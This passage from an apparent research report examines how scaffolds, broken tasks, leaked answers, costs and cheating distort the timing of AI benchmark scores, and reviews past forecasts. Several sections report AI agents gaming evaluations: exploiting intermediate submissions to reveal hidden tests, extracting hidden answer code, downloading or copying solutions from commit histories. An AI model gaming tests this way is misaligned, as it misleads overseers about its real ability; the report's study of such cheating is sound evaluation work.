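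OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

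Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress from Sol to Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

### Model and agent pairs on public leaderboards

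The gap between scaffolds is usually much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Terminal-Bench lists each score by model and agent, its term for the scaffold. Version 2.1 includes scores for six models in both Terminal-Bench's own agent, Terminus 2, and the model developer's agent.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
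| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of two to three points, so only the differences for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro exceed the combined margins. Gemini 3 Pro did considerably worse in Google's own agent than in Terminus 2.

*Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a personal web note, shows a much wider spread among six agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on the previous version of the benchmark. Their scores range from 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code to 81.8% for an agent called ForgeCode. Neither end of this range is reliable. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, which the maintainers rescored. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude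 Code's score with the same model rose by 12.1% after the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The other four agents differ by only 5.4 points.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers more kinds of work. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold designed for that benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

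They also found that the best scaffold depends on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. So testing every model in the same scaffold can favour some companies' models, even though the conditions are equal.

SWE-bench's maintainers accept this drawback in their common-agent ranking. They run every model on the 500 Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent and don't tune the setup for higher scores. This makes it easier to credit a rise in scores to the models, although some of them would score higher in other setups, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's.

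### Outside systems built on existing models

Researchers can also raise the frontier score without training a new model. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that an independent researcher built from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It works in three steps:

1. The system produces up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle. Some model calls receive the grids as text, some receive a picture and some write a program that transforms the grid. If the early candidates agree, the system skips the rest.
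2. Three separate GPT-5.2 calls, acting as judges, each read all the candidates along with their reasoning and choose a first and a second answer.
3. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the benchmark allows two attempts.

The different formats are meant to produce different mistakes. On the hardest puzzles, most candidates tend to share the same wrong rule, so a majority vote would be wrong. With judges, the system solved seven more of the 167 public test grids than with a majority vote, and the judges made up only 13% of its cost.

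ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for the system on 3 February 2026. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, the strongest of the three base models, had scored 52.9% alone, so the scaffold added 20 points. It might have added more if the privacy settings for the official run had let the models test their programs as they wrote them.

Land's system scored just under 75%, so it doesn't change the date when scores on ARC-AGI-2 first reached that level, although the shortfall is well within the test's margin of error. It scored 76.1% on the public puzzles, but Land had used those to tune it.

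Google's AI co-mathematician improved on its base model by even more. It runs parallel lines of investigation, requires rounds of review and gives the model mathematical tools. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that it solved 23 of 48 problems on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%, compared with 19% for its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 23 included three that no earlier system had solved.

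Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves in this test, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The 29-point gap is well above the margin of error, which is about 14 points on 48 problems. But we can't tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from the way the work was organised and how much from extra computation.

The co-mathematician scored 48%, but Epoch AI estimates that 40% of the problems were faulty. If that estimate is right and the system solved none of the faulty problems, it solved 80% of the valid ones. The frontier would then have passed 75% in May 2026, a month before Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected problems.

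### One benchmark timed twice

CORE-Bench Hard shows how much the time from 25% to 75% can depend on the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the HAL team, compares four models in CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold, and in Claude Code.

| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
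| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

These scores predate the team's grading corrections, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, about 36 points came from the scaffold and 17 from the grading.

With CORE-Agent alone, the frontier passed 25% in February 2025 and never reached 75%. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 30% that month in both of HAL's scaffolds. The CORE-Agent record rose to 51% in August and went no higher. In November, nine months after the frontier passed 25%, Opus 4.5 scored only 42% and Gemini 3 Pro 40%. An analyst with only these scores would record an unfinished climb of at least nine months and might think progress had stalled.

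If systems of any kind count, the record rose from 25% to 75% in about nine months, between February and November 2025. It was 62% in September and passed 75% in November with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. If the grading corrections had added as much to Sonnet 4.5's score as they did to Opus 4.5's, the record would have passed 75% in September, and the rise would have taken seven months.

Both records first pass 25% in February. But the leaderboard has no Claude Code runs with models older than Claude Sonnet 4, and an earlier model might have passed 25% with a better scaffold.

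On ARC-AGI-3, the dates when OpenAI's models reached 25% and 75% depend on the scaffold. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so they passed 25% in September 2026 and had not yet reached 75%. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol had already passed 25% by July, and Astra passed 75% in September. The comparison isn't exact, because Sol's higher score comes from the public games, which were somewhat easier for it than the rest of the benchmark.

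A record of the best system should also date each crossing by whichever came later, the model or its scaffold, because the scaffold may not have existed when the model was released. For Land's system, that date is no later than 15 December 2025, when he submitted it.

### When a scaffold shortens the climb

In the statistical model behind the ECI, a scaffold's help can count as extra capability. Let B₂₅ be the number of ECI points that the best scaffold adds when the frontier score reaches 25%, and B₇₅ the number it adds at 75%. Then:

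25-to-75 time = (width − (B₇₅ − B₂₅)) / capability growth per year

A scaffold changes the length of the climb only if the help it gives changes between the 25% and 75% crossings. The table shows an invented benchmark with a width of 15 points, on which the models themselves improve by 15.5 points a year. Month 0 is when the models would pass 25% without the scaffold's help.

| Scaffold's help at 25% | Scaffold's help at 75% | First crossing (month) | Second crossing (month) | 25-to-75 time (months) |
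|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 points | 4 points | −3.1 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| None | 4 points | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 points | None | −3.1 | 11.6 | 14.7 |

CORE-Bench resembles the third row, because Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent was largest for the newest model. This may happen on other benchmarks too, because companies increasingly train models to work in their own scaffolds, and outside developers may start building systems for a benchmark only after it becomes well known. In the last row, later models no longer need the scaffold.

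Scaffolds are unlikely to explain most of the difference between early and recent benchmarks, since the dated records mostly use one simple setup per benchmark. But they may explain part of the faster growth in the ECI and in time horizons. WeirdML's second version, which has a fixed setup and no outside tools, did not show this faster growth.

### Whether later models absorb the gain

Land expected the gap between his system and the best single model to narrow as models improved. A single model, the new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, overtook his system nine days after ARC Prize announced Land's result and 59 days after he submitted the system.

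The same has happened over a longer period on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, shows Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent as of September 2026. A year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.2% only with Anthropic's own setup.

These cases show that new models without elaborate scaffolds can outperform old models that have them. They don't show that scaffolds have stopped helping, because the new models might score even higher with them. To find out, testers have to run each generation with and without the scaffold.

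The few comparisons of this kind give conflicting results. The Center for AI Safety found that Codex CLI's advantage over Terminus 2 on SWE-Bench Pro was about 25 points for GPT-5 but only about 4 for GPT-5.4. This suggests the newer model can do more with a bare command line, although the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still gained 12 to 15 points from Codex CLI. On CORE-Bench, the gap between the two scaffolds grew as models improved. On ARC-AGI-3, both Sol and Astra did much better with retained reasoning.

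*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* offers two possible reasons for the growing gap. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1 did, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a fixed scaffold can understate progress once it is out of date.

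### What the scores cost

A higher score may also reflect a larger budget. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of running the record-setting models on three benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

Over the same period, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The two trends are compatible because the best models use far more computation. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record-setting run costs ten times as much as before.

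Gundlach and colleagues compared the growth in record scores with growth at a fixed cost to see how much the rising cost contributed. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of the record score rose by about 1.00 a year. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the log-odds rose by only 0.68 a year after adjusting for cost. The 25% and 75% thresholds on this test, corrected for guessing, are 1.72 log-odds apart, so the climb would take about 21 months at the first rate and 30 at the second.

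The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Record scores grew 12% faster than cost-adjusted ones on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on a set of competition mathematics problems. The GPQA Diamond result is also uncertain, because it includes only seven record-setting models and adjusting for cost among those seven alone made no difference.

Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone ($1.90), and scored 20 points higher. Unreliable service may have raised the cost. On the public puzzles, where the system cost $19.69 each, 84% of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed. A company's own high-computation mode can cost even more than a scaffold. The first version of Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $77.16 per puzzle and scored 45.1%.

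With a cost limit of $10 per puzzle, the top score on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize announced Land's result would therefore have been GPT-5.2's 52.9% rather than 72.9%.

Some scaffolds produce higher scores and cost less to run. Opus 4.5 cost $87 to run on CORE-Bench in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, where it scored 36 points lower. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $7,000 less in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. In these cases, a larger budget can't explain the higher score. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a higher reasoning setting, which uses more computation, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

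### Whether scaffold gains count as AI progress

One view is that a benchmark should test what a model can do with as little help as possible. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. On this view, a scaffold that supplies the strategy hides a weakness in the model. Land's case fits this argument well because a person chose the mix of text, pictures and code after months of testing.

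The opposing view is that tests should measure complete systems, because those are what people use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model in conditions few customers would choose. The HAL team has moved partly towards this view. It had assumed one scaffold could serve every model, but after the Opus 4.5 result it began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models.

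Models and scaffolds are also becoming harder to tell apart. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, where it could run its own code, and Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and other tools for individual games. A person would normally have built such tools into the scaffold.

A scaffold gain is real progress in what AI systems can do, but it matters more if it carries over to other tasks. Retained reasoning should help with almost any long task. Land's system also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles he had not used to design it, but those puzzles have the same format. Neither kind of gain shows that the underlying model has improved, so timing models' progress from 25% to 75% requires a fixed scaffold that doesn't hold newer models back. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses under separate labels, so each record can be timed separately.

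## Audits of faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating

Even with a fixed scaffold, the test itself can distort a score. A task may reject correct solutions, its answer may have leaked into the training data, or the model may cheat. Auditors have found these faults in some of the benchmarks where scores rose fastest. The faults can make scores reach 25% or 75% months earlier or later. Unsolvable tasks make progress look slower, while leaks and cheating make it look faster, though they would have to affect about half the tasks to halve the time from 25% to 75%.

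### How each fault moves the crossings

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are unsolvable, the highest possible score is 90%. A model that solves 25% of the solvable tasks then gets a raw score of 22.5%, and one that solves 75% of them gets 67.5%. An analyst who doesn't know about the faults will wait for raw scores of 25% and 75%, which require solving 27.8% and 83.3% of the solvable tasks. The analyst will therefore record both crossings late, and the delay will be much larger at 75%.

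Leaked answers make models reach both 25% and 75% sooner. A model that has memorised the answers to 10% of the tasks gets a raw score of 25% when it can solve only 16.7% unaided, and 75% when it can solve 72.2%. The 25% crossing moves more because a weak model has more failures for the leak to turn into passes. A constant leak therefore lengthens the measured climb. A leak can shorten the climb only if it grows during that time. This is plausible, since solutions spread online after a benchmark comes out and later models train on newer data. Undetected cheating has the same effects if it turns a given share of failures into passes.

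The table assumes that the unaided score on sound tasks follows a logistic curve and takes 12 months to rise from 25% to 75%.

| Fault | 25% crossing | 75% crossing | Measured time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks unsolvable | 0.8 months late | 2.8 months late | 14.0 |
| 10% of answers leaked throughout | 2.8 months early | 0.8 months early | 14.0 |
| Leak grows from 0% to 10% | On time | 0.8 months early | 11.2 |
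| Leak grows from 0% to 30% | On time | 2.8 months early | 9.2 |
| Leak grows from 0% to 50% | On time | 6.0 months early | 6.0 |

On the benchmarks with complete records, scores rose two to five times as fast in the later period as in the early one. Leaks alone could explain even a doubling only if half the answers on a typical later benchmark leaked during the climb from 25% to 75%.

### SWE-bench Verified

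OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

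In 49 of those tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to change a Python code-checking tool, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three. The other seven tasks have assorted faults.

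The 59.4% covers only the audited tasks, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. That choice overrepresents faulty tests, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail. The other 362 tasks are solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests may be too lenient. If none of them has a serious fault, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is 16.4%.

If 16.4% of tasks are unsolvable, the 25% and 75% thresholds would be raw scores of 21% and 63%. OpenAI reports that the top score was already 74.9% six months before the audit, around August 2025. The frontier would then have passed the upper threshold at least three months before November 2025, the date in the uncorrected data, and the 13-month minimum between thresholds in those data would no longer hold.

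But the faulty tasks can't all be unsolvable. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of the faults were less serious than the auditors thought, or the model had information that the task descriptions lack.

Direct evidence supports the second explanation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

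OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised solutions. GPT-5 received each task's description, tests and original solution, then questioned the three models over 15 turns. A judge model graded the replies, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution exactly, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

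These examples prove that solutions leaked, but they don't show how many points the leaks added. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, and a model that remembers a solution might have been able to solve the task without it. The audit casts more doubt on small gains near 80%, where the remaining failures are concentrated in faulty tasks, than on the earlier rise from 33%.

### SWE-bench Pro

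OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The uncorrected 25-to-75 time was therefore eight months at most.

An automated filter first examined each public task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed the agents' findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate applies to the whole public set, because the filter examined every task in it. It could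 still be too low, since the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Some of the faults raise scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault engineers named most often was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The AI agents' figure was 4.1%. In an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, overly lenient tests were the most common problem. The audit also found a task whose tests require a wrong result because the project's original code confused "is one of" with "is not one of".

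Models scored 80.3% on a benchmark with about 30% broken tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The score ceiling is therefore not 70%, and the usual rescaling doesn't work. The score on the sound tasks was still at most 33% at the start (if every pass was on a sound task) and at least 72% at the end (if models passed every broken task).

Even on these least favourable assumptions, the score on sound tasks rose by almost 39 points in eight months. On a logistic curve, going from 25% to 75% at that pace would take about 11 months, compared with about 7 for the raw scores. Broken tasks could therefore make a climb look a good deal shorter than it was, but not enough to make two years look like eight months.

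This calculation doesn't rule out cheating on the sound tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public logs of past code changes. Memorised solutions seem to have been a smaller problem. In its February test, OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

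*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. On SWE-bench Pro, a second score would replace the range of 72% to 100% with a measured figure.

### FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. After a human review, it released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems (38%).

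Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed similar. This suggests that most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the repair, and that of Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to about 76%.

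These scores allow a rough test of the rescaling method. If models had failed all the faulty problems and nothing else changed, dividing the old scores by 0.62 would predict the new ones. The prediction of 77% for the co-mathematician is almost exactly right, but the prediction of 57% for GPT-5.5 is about 15 points too low. The new scores have wide margins of error, and the old and new results come from different sources and settings, so two systems aren't enough to show whether rescaling tends to correct too little.

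A chart that joined the two versions would show GPT-5.5 gaining 37 points between April and June, even though the model had not changed.

Better AI models also made the errors easier to find. Digital Applied reports that early human reviews had suggested only about one problem in 20 needed correction. OpenAI says models can now inspect tasks in more depth than was previously practical. Older benchmarks may therefore appear to have fewer errors because nobody has checked them with the same tools, which would bias a comparison of early and recent climbs.

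### Tests for contamination

Testers estimate how much a leak affects a model's score by comparing its scores on tasks it may have seen with its scores on similar tasks it can't have seen. Asking the model to recite a solution can prove a leak but can't measure this effect.

Fresh tasks written after a model's training data ends can help show whether leaked answers raised its score. Suppose a new model scores 85% on the old tasks and 70% on the fresh ones. The gap may come from leaks, or the fresh tasks may be harder. If an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 60% on the old tasks and 55% on the fresh ones, then difficulty accounts for roughly 5 of the 15 points and leaks may account for the other 10. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites LiveBench as a benchmark that limits contamination by drawing on recent sources. But each update starts a new score record.

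Testers can also rewrite old tasks, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem so that the same method gives a different answer. A model that gives the original answer has probably memorised it. A general drop in scores is harder to interpret, because rewriting can make a problem more difficult or introduce mistakes.

The FrontierMath repair was an accidental version of this test. A model that had memorised a wrong answer would have lost a point when the repair corrected it. Rankings were similar before and after, which is weak evidence that no company's models had memorised many of the faulty answers.

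Keeping the tasks private prevents most leaks, but benchmarks differ in who can see the private tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details of this arrangement. According to Digital Applied, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI withholds 20 of the Tier 4 problems from it. OpenAI's access can't explain the record 88% on the corrected Tier 4, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set that record and Epoch AI says only OpenAI has this access.

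### The gap between private and public benchmarks

In an informal analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed models by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks but by only 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Contamination could explain the difference. The analysis measured the lag at a series of score thresholds, usually five points apart, by counting the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score.

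The analysts suspect that developers of open models filter public test tasks out of their training data less thoroughly, or tune their models more heavily for well-known tests. If so, open models reach a given score on public benchmarks several months before they have the ability that score is supposed to measure.

Other explanations could account for some or all of the difference:

- The private benchmarks test different skills. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private, and open models trailed furthest on those.
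- To protect private tasks, testers often run open models through outside companies that promise not to keep the data. Technical faults at those companies can lower the models' scores.
- Closed developers have had some exposure to certain private sets, such as FrontierMath. This would bring their crossings forward and widen the private gap.
- Many public scores come from the developers themselves, who can choose favourable settings.

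The gap narrowed until January 2025 and then widened on both kinds of benchmark. This suggests that public scores still reflect real differences between models, even if they understate the size of those differences.

The comparison has little bearing on how long frontier models take to go from 25% to 75%. Closed models set most of the records, and if leaks inflated closed and open models' scores equally, the gap between them would not change. Measuring inflation at the frontier requires testing the same closed models on matched public and private tasks.

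### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

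The model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

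A horizon of 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings above one of 11.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as 18 months of progress.

The estimate is so sensitive because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few results can determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%.

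Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but here it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. It used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing models.

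Cheating has a more limited effect on an ordinary benchmark score. If a model passes 8% of tasks by cheating, counting those passes as failures lowers its score by 8 percentage points. That could still change which release crosses a threshold, especially when cheating rates vary widely between companies' models.

Recent tests found that cheating rates differ widely between AI models. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In a separate set of 25 scenarios from the testing company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

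The two results for Opus 5.5 show that the cheating rate depends on the test, so analysts can't subtract a rate measured on one benchmark from a score on another. METR says the wording of instructions probably affects cheating too. Some leading models have low rates, so cheating doesn't necessarily increase as scores rise. If undetected cheating helped one model reach 25% and a model that cheated less later reached 75%, the measured time would be too long.

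### Training on the skill and training on the answers

Developers can raise a benchmark score without leaks or cheating by training a model on the skill the benchmark tests. For example, a model might practise on thousands of software bugs that aren't in SWE-bench. It would then also do better on new bugs of the same kind, unlike a model that had memorised the benchmark's solutions.

Training on the answers therefore inflates the measured pace, because the score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Training on the skill produces a real gain, so the 25-to-75 time is accurate for that kind of task, though misleading as a measure of the pace of AI progress in general.

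Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is "pretty sure" that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can also answer similar science questions. That would suggest the scores reflect skill more than memorised answers, though this is his judgement, not the result of a controlled test. Even if he is right, the same models may not be able to do the rest of a scientist's work.

Some knowledge can count as either skill or a leak. A model that has read Django's release notes is better at real work on Django, but on SWE-bench Verified it can also learn from them a requirement that the task description leaves out. A point earned this way reflects skill if the benchmark is meant to test familiarity with a project, and a leak if it is meant to test the ability to solve a problem from its description.

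A private test set keeps developers from training a model on the answers, but they can still train it on the skill being tested. They may do so without aiming at any benchmark, because tasks that a computer can check are convenient for both training and testing. This may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks.

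## How forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores fairly well up to about a year ahead. There is little evidence that they can do this further ahead, or from a benchmark's first few low scores. They have predicted too little progress more often than too much. They underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU, OSWorld, the hacking test Cybench and the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified and an image recognition test.

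### What two early scores can predict

Suppose the best score on a 100-task benchmark is 5%, and six months later it is 10%. If the score follows a logistic curve over time, its log-odds rise at a steady rate, and the 25-to-75 time is:

25-to-75 time = 2 ln 3 × months between the scores / rise in log-odds

The log-odds rose by 0.75, so the climb should take about 18 months. But a score of 10% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 points, so the same model could easily have scored 7% or 13% on another 100 similar tasks.

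| Second score | Rise in log-odds | Implied 25-to-75 time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.36 | 37 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 18 |
| 13% | 1.04 | 13 |

The first score is uncertain too, which widens the range, though some of the luck cancels out if both models attempt the same tasks. A larger test narrows the range. With 1,000 tasks, one standard error either way would give 16 to 21 months.

Waiting also improves the forecast. If the score stays on the same curve, it reaches 33% after 18 months, and one standard error either way then gives a range of 16 to 20 months. But by then the score will have passed 25% three months earlier.

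Early scores also can't show where the curve will level off. A curve with a ceiling of 60% can fit scores of 5% and 10% just as well as one with a ceiling of 100%. After a year, the two curves predict scores of 18% and 19%, which are too close to tell apart on 100 tasks. After two years they predict 41% and 51%, and the curve with the 60% ceiling never reaches 75%.

Even a precise estimate can turn out wrong when methods change. The record on MATH rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 8.8% in April 2022. If it had kept that pace along a logistic curve, it would have taken nine years to go from 25% to 75%. But Google's Minerva took the record past 25% in June 2022, and the rise to 75% took about two years.

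### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks, including MATH, for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

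| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered the scores that models reached on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025.

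The size of the miss on MATH depends partly on how answers were scored and when the result was published. Minerva scored 50.3% by taking a vote over many answers to each problem. With a single answer per problem it scored 33.6%, which is still far above the forecast. Google published the result on the day the question resolved. If it had published a day later, the record would have been about 9%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

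Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. That may explain the miss on MMLU, but probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Minerva reached that score in 2022.

The next round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023, was more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU record reached 86.4%, the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, for which their median forecast was 72.5%.

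For MATH, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add, rather than only extending a line. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the real gain was about 19. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. A forecast made this way can account for a change of method, but only one the forecaster has thought of. Steinhardt also made his forecast after Minerva had shown how large a jump was possible.

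From these results and a separate tournament, Steinhardt concluded that AI experts who made formal predictions did better than superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting in general. The tournament's questions were about 2024 and later, so he had to compare its forecasts with those on Metaculus rather than with outcomes. But the Forecasting Research Institute's later *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

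### The survey for 2025

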